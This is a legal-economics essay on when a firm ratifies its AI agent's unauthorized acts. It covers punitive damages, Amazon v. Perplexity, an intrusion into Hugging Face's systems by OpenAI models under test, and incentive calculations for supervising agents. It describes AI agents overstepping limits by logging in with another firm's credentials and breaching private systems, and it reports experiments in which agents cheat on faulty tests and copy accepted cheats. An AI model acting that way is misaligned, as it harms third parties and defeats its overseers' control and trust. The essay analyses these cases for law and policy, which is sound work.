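Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages needs clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. A corporate employer pays punitive damages for an employee's wrong only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved in one of the ways the statute lists, such as ratifying it. The California Supreme Court has held that ratification for this purpose requires actual knowledge of the conduct and its outrageous nature.

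In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court limited the term "managing agent" to people with substantial authority over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. A job title alone is not enough. The employee in that case qualified because she managed eight stores and at least 65 employees. The firm's purchasing manager might qualify if she set its policy for collecting competitors' data, but probably not if she only chose suppliers under someone else's rules.

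R would therefore have a much stronger claim for punitive damages if the purchasing manager had told a director how the AI agent got the prices and the director had told her to keep using them. Even then, R would need to show more than a decision to keep a useful spreadsheet. The director's conduct would look worse if R had already complained and the director had told the staff to hide the login. S could not recover punitive damages in California for the firm's mere refusal to pay for the parts, because section 3294 excludes breach of contract.

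It is less clear how section 3294 would apply to an AI agent that is not an employee. R might argue that the section's protections for employers do not apply, but it would still have to prove that the firm was guilty of oppression, fraud or malice. A program's use of a password would be weak evidence of that unless a person had approved the use or been indifferent to it.

### Permission that the firm cannot give

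The firm can ratify a purchase and so give the AI agent the permission it lacked, but it cannot give R's permission to enter R's site. The law firm Venable draws this distinction between internal authorization and external legality, noting that agency doctrines do not expand lawful access to other people's systems.

Section 2313 of California's Civil Code provides that no unauthorized act can become valid retroactively "to the prejudice of third persons, without their consent". The firm cannot give up R's claim, though R could do so by signing a release. So ratifying the login would expose the firm to liability without giving it a defense.

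Ratification can cure a wrong when the principal's own permission was the only thing missing. If a firm's AI agent opens the firm's payroll records without permission, the firm can approve the access afterwards because the records are its own. If the agent also reads an employee's medical file, the firm's approval does not affect the employee's privacy claim.

Governments have occasionally been able to defeat a claim by approving the act afterwards. In *Buron v. Denman* (1848), a Spanish slave trader sued Joseph Denman, a British naval officer who had burned his slave barracks in West Africa and freed the people held there. The British government had approved Denman's actions after the fact. The court treated that approval as equivalent to a prior order, which made Denman's actions an act of state against a foreigner abroad, so the claim failed. A private firm has no comparable power over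 R.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the difference between a user's permission and a website owner's. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose AI assistant can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and shop for them. On March 9, 2026, federal district judge Maxine Chesney in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had.

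Chesney also ordered Perplexity to destroy Amazon data it had already obtained through the access, eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold on March 17 and vacated it on August 4.

The appeals court treated the customer as the one accessing Amazon's computers, and did not hold that a customer can give permission on Amazon's behalf. Its reason was that Perplexity did not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Comet's assistant took screenshots on the customer's machine and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions. Cooley notes that the result might be different for an AI agent that had more autonomy or connected to a website from its provider's own servers.

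On September 10, the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, which is now back in the district court, according to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which it relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). There has been no final judgment.

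Amazon's customers had told the AI agent to shop on Amazon before it did so, so they had nothing to ratify. The dispute was over Amazon's permission, which the customers could not give before or after the agent acted. R's case differs because the AI agent lacked permission from both the firm and R.

The appeals court's reasoning could still help R show that the firm accessed its site. R's investigation costs would probably exceed the $5,000 minimum loss for the kind of claim Amazon brought under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute. But that claim requires intentional access, and the firm did not know about the login when it happened. R would have to persuade the court that the firm's later approval could satisfy the intent requirement.

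Under *Henderson*, a plaintiff can use ratification to sue over a violation of a federal statute. But the hacking statute also creates crimes. McCarthy reports that the Ninth Circuit relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. A court worried about making ordinary users criminals would probably be reluctant to treat a user's keeping the results as proof that she had intended the intrusion.

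Users may instead face contract claims, since Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. In September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that an unauthorized AI agent violates conditions its customers have accepted. Suppose a user tells her AI agent not to shop on Amazon, but it buys goods there anyway and she keeps them. By keeping them, she approves the purchase, which could make it harder for her to disown the breach of Amazon's terms, since both involved Amazon and the agent bought the goods by breaching those terms.

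### Using the prices after learning their source

If R's prices are trade secrets, R can sue over their use without proving ratification. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act can make it unlawful to use a secret without consent when the user knows, or has reason to know, that it came through someone who acquired it by improper means. Most states have a similar rule.

Suppose the manager receives the price comparison on Monday and uses it on Tuesday with no reason to suspect anything. On Wednesday, R's lawyer sends her a letter with proof of the login. Using the prices on Tuesday would not ordinarily break this rule, but using them again on Thursday could. R can therefore give the firm the necessary knowledge by writing to it, even if the AI agent's report left out the login.

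The rule is hard to apply to AI agents because it refers to information that came through "a person" who used improper means. The firm could argue that only software had used the login. R might answer that the software was the firm's tool, so the firm itself had acquired the prices. R could also rely on a separate part of the definition, which covers secrets acquired by accident or mistake. That part applies if, before the firm materially changed its position, it knew or had reason to know that the prices were secret and had been acquired by accident or mistake.

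The accident rule fits R's case fairly well. If the firm had relied on the prices to sign a year-long supply contract before Wednesday, it might have materially changed its position. If it had only saved the spreadsheet, it would have little excuse to keep using it. Either way, the manager should not assume that she can use the prices just because she did not tell the AI agent to get them.

Even if the prices were secret enough to qualify, R's compensation would depend on how the firm used them. A court could award R's loss from the use, any additional profit the firm made, or a reasonable royalty. The $20,000 cost of the investigation would be harder to recover on this basis because the login caused it, not the firm's use of the prices on Thursday. R could recover that cost more easily if the court accepted ratification.

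Defamation law similarly distinguishes the first act from later acts. If the manager forwards the false email about counterfeit parts to another supplier, she has published the accusation herself. R could sue over that publication without proving that she ratified the AI agent's earlier emails, but R would still have to prove the usual elements of defamation, including the necessary degree of fault.

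Ceasing to use R's prices would protect the firm mainly against claims based on later use, since the access itself may create liability, as Venable warns. It would also be evidence that the firm had not ratified the login.

### Approval after a crime

Approving a crime after it is complete does not ordinarily make someone guilty of it. Criminal law generally requires the prohibited act and the necessary state of mind to occur at the same time. If the AI agent used the login on Monday and the manager first heard about it on Friday, her approval then cannot show that she intended the access on Monday.

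The rules on accomplices also look at what someone knew before the crime was over. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a drug deal in which someone had fired a gun. To convict a participant of aiding the gun offense, the government had to prove that he knew about the gun early enough to choose whether to continue. A person who learns about a crime after it has ended can't make that choice.

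The manager commits none of the following crimes by simply approving of the login, but she can still commit a crime by what she does next. If she tells the AI agent to use R's login again, she intends the new access. Federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly receive or possess a stolen trade secret, if the person intends to benefit someone other than the owner and intends or knows that this will injure the owner. Destroying the AI agent's logs to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime.

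Someone who helps an offender escape punishment may be an accessory after the fact. This offense would be hard to apply if no person had committed a crime. A program cannot be imprisoned, so a manager who hid the logs would not be helping it escape punishment, but she might be protecting an employee who had deliberately given it R's password.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Cohen and colleagues, directs the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, including the use of AI agents to access data unlawfully when someone later uses the data for an unlawful purpose. The order may make prosecutors more interested in what the firm did with R's prices, but it does not change the intent that the hacking statute requires.

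Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company that deliberately disables an AI model's safeguards could be liable for recklessly causing damage. The provision they discuss requires intentional access, so recklessness about the damage would not be enough on its own. In Britain, the main computer-crime law dates from 1990 and may not cover reckless or negligent release of a dangerous AI system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. Both arguments concern decisions people make before an intrusion. A company's approval afterwards might be evidence that it had expected or wanted the intrusion, but it would not replace proof of the company's earlier state of mind.

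### The Hugging Face test result

OpenAI was testing its models when they breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had notified law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) later said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

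If OpenAI had adopted the test result as a valid success while knowing about the intrusion, Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI ratified what the models did. For that argument to succeed, the court would have to treat software as capable of an act that OpenAI could ratify. The argument also looks weak on the reported facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the intrusion did not improve the score and that the company quarantined the main model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI therefore had no better score to keep, and its response looks much more like repudiation than approval.

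Keeping a record of the result would not necessarily be approval either. OpenAI needed to find out what had happened, and law enforcement might need the same evidence. A company could keep the full record but mark the score invalid and refuse to use it in decisions about the model. Publishing the score as proof of the model's ability, without mentioning the intrusion, would be much stronger evidence that the company had accepted how the model got it.

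Neither keeping nor discarding the score could make the intrusion lawful, because only Hugging Face could have permitted access to its private systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement could matter if Hugging Face sought punitive damages, but it was not consent to the access or a promise to give up legal claims.

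A later misuse claim would depend more on how OpenAI used Hugging Face's data than on whether it kept the score. The score is information about OpenAI's own model, so keeping it need not involve using anything that belongs to Hugging Face. But a developer that copied another company's private data and used it to build a product, knowing how its model had obtained the data, could commit a new wrong under trade secret law, even if it deleted the model's score. Neither company's statement describes OpenAI using Hugging Face's data this way.

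## Whether ratification makes firms supervise their agents more or less

A firm that discovers its AI agent used an intrusion to produce its work can usually avoid ratifying the intrusion by promptly giving up the result. A firm can also avoid ratification by never learning of the intrusion. Whether ratification leads firms to supervise their agents more closely depends largely on which option is cheaper.

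### Why firms might look more or less

A firm that may have to pay for an intrusion if it knowingly keeps the results has a reason to check its AI agent's output and reject whatever came from unauthorized steps. If it keeps having to reject useful work, it also has a reason to fix the agent. And because willful ignorance can count as ratification, the firm can't safely ignore signs that the agent acted without authorization.

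Some law firms gave similar advice after the Ninth Circuit allowed a jury to decide whether USA Funds had ratified its debt collectors' calls. Proskauer warned that forwarding complaints to the intermediary contractor was no longer enough. It recommended that companies set standards for subcontractors and actively monitor them, including those they have no contract with. Manatt read the decision as a warning to lenders that do not police their collectors. If clients followed this advice, the ruling led to more supervision.

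But the same case could also lead firms to supervise less, because USA Funds' own audits helped the plaintiff. Federal law required USA Funds to conduct regular audits, so it could not simply have stopped. A firm that uses an AI agent to buy parts probably has no such duty, and if it never checks the agent's work, it will have no findings to ignore.

### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers can show how strong these incentives are. They are not estimates of how often real AI agents misbehave.

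Suppose an AI agent's run produces output worth $20,000 to a firm. There is a 5% chance that the run included an unauthorized step that has already cost a third party $100,000. Inspecting the run costs $500 and always finds the step if there is one. The firm can also pay for prevention before the run, such as restricting which logins the agent can access. Prevention cuts the chance of an unauthorized step to 1%. Assume for now that victims always find out who harmed them and that a liable firm pays the full $100,000.

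If only actual knowledge binds the firm, it does best by not inspecting, because it then keeps the $20,000 and owes nothing. If it inspects, it pays $500 and discards the output 5% of the time, which leaves it with $18,500 on average. The firm also gains nothing from prevention because it keeps the output either way.

Now suppose a warning always reveals the step, and the firm must then discard the output or pay for the harm. It will discard the output, since keeping $20,000 of output is not worth a $100,000 liability. Prevention reduces the chance of losing the output by four percentage points, so it saves the firm 4% of $20,000, or $800.

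Under strict liability, the firm pays whenever the step occurs, regardless of what it knew or what it does with the output. Prevention therefore saves the firm 4% of $100,000, or $4,000.

| Rule | Firm's average return without prevention | With prevention, before paying for it | Most it would pay for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actual knowledge binds, and there is no warning | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
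| A warning always reveals the step | $19,000 | $19,800 | $800 |
| Strict liability | $15,000 | $19,000 | $4,000 |

The firm would therefore buy prevention costing $600 under either of the last two rules. If prevention cost $1,500, the firm would buy it only under strict liability, even though prevention would save third parties $4,000 on average.

A firm that can always repudiate never loses more than the value of the output, however much harm its AI agent did. If the harm had been only $10,000, the firm would have kept the output and paid for the harm, and the warning would have given it the same incentive as strict liability. So ratification gives firms a reasonable incentive when the harm is small compared with the benefit. The incentive is much weaker in cases like R's, where the firm saved $500 by using R's prices and R spent $20,000 investigating the login. With the same probabilities,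 preventing the login would be worth $20 per run to the firm under ratification and $800 under strict liability.

Discarding the output also doesn't compensate the victim. Little is lost if the output is a box of parts that the seller can resell, but if it is a $20,000 market analysis, the firm throws away useful work and the victim still has a $100,000 loss.

### When the assumptions change

A firm that switches off the warnings gains an average of $1,000 per run because it no longer has to discard any output. A court might treat this as willful ignorance and make the firm pay $100,000 for each harmful step, but the firm still gains on average unless its chance of losing such a case is above 20%. The plaintiff would have to discover the intrusion and then prove why someone changed a setting. A firm that bought a product without warnings would be harder to accuse, so some customers might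 prefer software that reports less.

Strict liability also gives firms less incentive to prevent harm if victims rarely detect it. If only one victim in five traces the loss to the firm, the expected payment for each harmful step falls from $100,000 to $20,000, and prevention is worth only $800, the same as under ratification with a warning. If only one in ten does, a firm that receives a warning would do better financially by keeping the output and hoping that nobody sues. Prevention would then be worth $400 under either rule.

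Suppose negligence law required the firm to keep and review logs, and made it pay for the whole harm if it didn't. Not looking would yield $15,000 on average and inspecting would still yield $18,500, so the firm would inspect. However, once it had inspected and discarded any tainted output, it would have met its duty, and prevention would still be worth only $800 to the firm. A court would also need to ask whether the firm should have paid for prevention. It probably should have, because prevention would cost $1,500 and save others an expected $4,000.

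A duty to review logs is also weak because breaching it may not cause the harm. In the example, the harm has already happened by the time anyone can inspect the run, so a negligence claim based on not reading the log afterwards would normally fail. The claim would be stronger if someone could have stopped the run partway through, or if an earlier log had recorded the AI agent using the same login.

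### Liability that punishes looking

Strict liability can discourage firms from monitoring their employees. Monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law, but it also makes the government more likely to discover the offenses that still occur. If this added liability is greater than the savings from deterrence, a strictly liable firm will choose not to monitor. Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) developed it into a comparison of liability rules in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*.

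In an example from Arlen and Kraakman, five employees commit an offense if the firm doesn't monitor them, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offense, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm does monitor, only three employees commit the offense, but the chance of detecting each rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine widens this gap and makes monitoring less attractive.

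Under ratification, inspecting an agent's work can give a firm the knowledge that makes it liable, whereas under strict liability an inspection may produce evidence of a wrong for which the firm was already liable. This difference need not make firms more reluctant to inspect under ratification, because a firm that finds an unauthorized action can repudiate it and lose only the value of the output.

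Suppose that, in the earlier example, one victim in five would normally find out, but victims always find out about anything the firm discovers. Under ratification, inspecting costs the firm $1,500 on average, made up of the $500 fee and $1,000 of discarded output. Under strict liability it costs $4,500, because the firm pays the $500 fee and its expected payments to victims rise by $4,000, from $1,000 to $5,000. Strict liability can therefore discourage firms from looking for harm more than ratification does, even though it gives them good reason to prevent it.

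This is close to Arlen and Kraakman's general conclusion. They think strict liability is usually better for encouraging prevention and for making firms consider the full cost of an activity before deciding how much of it to do. They prefer to encourage monitoring, investigation and reporting with liability that depends on whether the firm did those things, so in many cases they recommend combining the two kinds of liability.

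Arlen and Kraakman mainly analyze deliberate wrongs by employees, who may behave better if they expect to get caught. Kolt's work on monitoring suggests that an AI agent doesn't fear dismissal or prison, so inspections do less to deter it. They help mainly if the firm uses what it learns, for example by removing a stray password before the next run. Arlen and Kraakman recognize that a strictly liable firm may still monitor if catching one offense lets it prevent others. That gives a firm that runs the same AI agent every night a reason to inspect, but a firm that uses one for a single purchase has very little reason to do so.

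### The last chance to correct a mistake

The economist Eric Rasmusen views ratification more favorably in *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (2004). He argues that many agency rules place the loss from an agent's mistaken contract on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Usually this is the principal, who chooses the agent, gives the instructions and can check negotiations at random. The third party also has some advantages, because it is present when the deal is made and may notice an obvious error.

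Rasmusen compares ratification to "last clear chance", a doctrine in accident law under which a defendant is liable if he had the last opportunity to prevent the harm. By this reasoning, a principal who could easily correct a mistaken contract but doesn't should have to honor it, no matter who was careless earlier. The comparison fits S's case well, because once the purchasing manager learns about the $8,000 order, she can return the unused parts for the cost of shipping, while S may not know that anything is wrong.

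Ratification also leaves S with some reason to be careful. If the firm has given S no grounds to think the AI agent was authorized, S risks getting the parts back, so it might call the firm to confirm a large first order. Under the tool view, S could usually rely on the order without asking anyone. But calls are a burden for the firm too. As Rasmusen points out about human agents, there is less point in using one if every seller has to check with the principal.

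The comparison with last clear chance does not work for R, because the intrusion is over before the manager learns about it. The best economic argument for ratifying contracts therefore gives little support to ratifying completed wrongs. Rasmusen's article is about contracts and leaves agents' torts aside, so this is not an objection to it.

### How much human reviewers catch

The calculation assumed that inspection always finds the unauthorized step. People are much less reliable, at least when an AI agent asks them for permission many times in a row.

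Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual commands. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

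Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software showed them a clearly dangerous command and asked for permission to run it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

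These results fit automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily, but boredom could also explain them. The testers had none of their own projects at stake, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make the automated check the default. Still, 13.6% is so low that human review would probably look weak even if people did several times better when protecting their own systems.

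These requests came before the AI agent acted, so approving one would be authorization, not ratification. But reviewing a finished run also depends on people noticing something unusual among many routine steps. If the inspector in the calculation caught only 13.6% of unauthorized steps, and the firm owed nothing for those she honestly missed, prevention would be worth about $109 to the firm instead of $800.

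Poor review can also create misleading evidence. If an employee clicks "approve" on a log entry about R's login without reading it, the firm might have to explain that its reviewer approves entries without reading them. A firm worried about this might prefer software that blocks suspicious steps before they happen.

Automated checks also have difficulty judging consent. In the earlier Anthropic article, the check missed 17% of 52 real commands that went beyond what users had permitted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the command as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A court deciding whether a user ratified a particular step has to make the same kind of judgment.

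People seem to pay more attention when there is more to decide. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents for approval. This suggests that a firm might learn more from a short report listing every new login, payment and false statement than from hundreds of separate approval requests.

Many users also turn off permission requests, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Most of them probably find the requests tiresome, so a court should not infer willful ignorance from that setting alone.

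### When other agents see an accepted cheat

Keeping output that an AI agent produced through unauthorized actions might also affect what agents do next. The best evidence is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading commercial models. It tests how AI agents behave, not how legal rules affect firms. In most of the experiments, software labeled code "accepted" if it passed its tests, and nobody had decided to keep a benefit.

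Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Writing code designed to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also placed agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, and other models differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

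Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that the record showed them how. Agents were also more likely to copy a cheat labeled as accepted than the same cheat labeled as rejected.

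After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if nothing had yet labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted. The effect of an accepted cheat also carried over to new tasks. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on another problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty. When the record was empty on both problems, 32% did. This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

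All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are only weak evidence about an AI agent that uses someone else's login to compare prices. Still, they suggest that a firm shouldn't treat the 5% chance in the calculation as fixed. If the firm saves the comparison made with that login in a shared memory as an example of good work, its agents may be more likely to use someone else's login again.

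Suppose this doubled the chance in the next run to 10%. Under strict liability, the firm's expected costs would rise by $5,000. Under ratification with a warning, they would rise by only $1,000, because the firm could discard the next result too. Marking the comparison as rejected might also not be enough, because other agents could copy the method if the file still shows how to get into R's site. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

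### Duties to keep and read logs

The simplest remedy for deliberate ignorance is to require firms to keep records. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to be better at judging monitoring equipment, such as tape recorders, than human effort. A court can more easily check whether a brokerage firm recorded all its calls than whether a supervisor listened carefully. Similarly, it can check whether a firm kept its AI agent's log for a year. A logging duty would also help people like R trace an intrusion, which would strengthen every other form of liability.

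A duty to read the logs would be harder to define. If 5% of runs include an unauthorized step and inspecting a run costs $500, inspecting every run costs $10,000 per unauthorized step found. That might be worthwhile for an AI agent that can transfer large sums, but not for one that orders office supplies. A more sensible duty would cover runs that triggered a warning, runs involving new logins or large payments, and a random sample of the rest.

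Company directors already have a limited duty of oversight. DeMott (1997) quotes a Delaware test for whether a director has shown a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise reasonable oversight. If a board ignored years of complaints about its AI agents, that might count as such a failure, but leaving one log unread clearly would not.

### Presuming that the firm knew

A court or legislature could instead presume that a firm knows whatever is in its AI agent's log. In the calculation, a firm that kept tainted output would then owe $100,000 whether or not it had looked. It would earn $15,000 on average without inspecting and $18,500 by inspecting, so it would inspect.

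This works only if inspection is effective. If human reviewers caught 13.6% of unauthorized steps, inspecting would yield about $15,044, barely more than doing nothing. An automated check that caught 89% at the same cost would yield $18,060. A firm that had to rely on human reviewers would gain little from inspecting but would have almost as much reason to pay for prevention as under strict liability.

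That may be a good result, but it would be close to strict liability. If lawmakers want strict liability for AI agents, they would do better to adopt it openly, and then liability would not depend on whether the firm kept the output.

A presumption limited to clear warnings sent to a person at the firm would be easier to justify. Rasmusen describes *Metropolitan Club v. Hopper*, a 1927 case in which a club's secretary, without authority, ordered supplies for a restaurant company in the club's building. The club regularly received copies of the bills and ignored them, so the court did not let it deny that the secretary was acting as its agent. A manager who gets an email headed "Your AI agent used a login that does not belong to you" is in much the same position.

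Such a presumption should also cover warnings that reach junior employees responsible for the AI agent. Otherwise, the firm could avoid it by sending every alert to someone too junior to trigger it. ProMarket, introducing later research by Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser, similarly says that corporate criminal laws can weaken deterrence when they hold a company liable only for wrongs by its board or senior management.

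### Protecting firms that own up

A firm that finds an intrusion can reject the output without telling the victim. If ratification were the only basis for liability, the firm would lose nothing more by disclosing the intrusion. But R might use the disclosure to sue for negligence, so the firm's lawyers may advise it to delete the prices and say nothing.

By the end of 1996, according to Arlen and Kraakman, at least 18 US states had responded to this problem by letting companies keep some internal environmental audits out of legal proceedings. This makes auditing safer for the company, but victims and prosecutors cannot use the findings. Another approach lets the government use the findings against employees but not against the company. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust officials to ignore what the audits revealed. Neither rule would suit R, which needs the firm's records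 to find out who entered its site and how.

Arlen and Kraakman prefer to reduce the penalty for firms that monitor and report, rather than remove it. Suppose again that one victim in five finds out. If a firm that disclosed the intrusion paid $100,000 and a firm caught hiding it paid $500,000, the expected payment would be $100,000 either way. The firm would no longer gain by staying quiet, and prevention would again be worth $4,000. Ordinary damages only compensate for the actual loss, so the larger payment would require punitive damages or a statute, and a court would have to estimate how often victims find out.

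Under existing law, courts could take the smaller step of treating prompt repudiation and disclosure as strong evidence against both ratification and punitive damages, while leaving the victim free to seek compensation on other grounds. To recover the $20,000, R would still have to prove that the firm was careless with the login or committed some other wrong, but R would at least know from the disclosure whom to sue.
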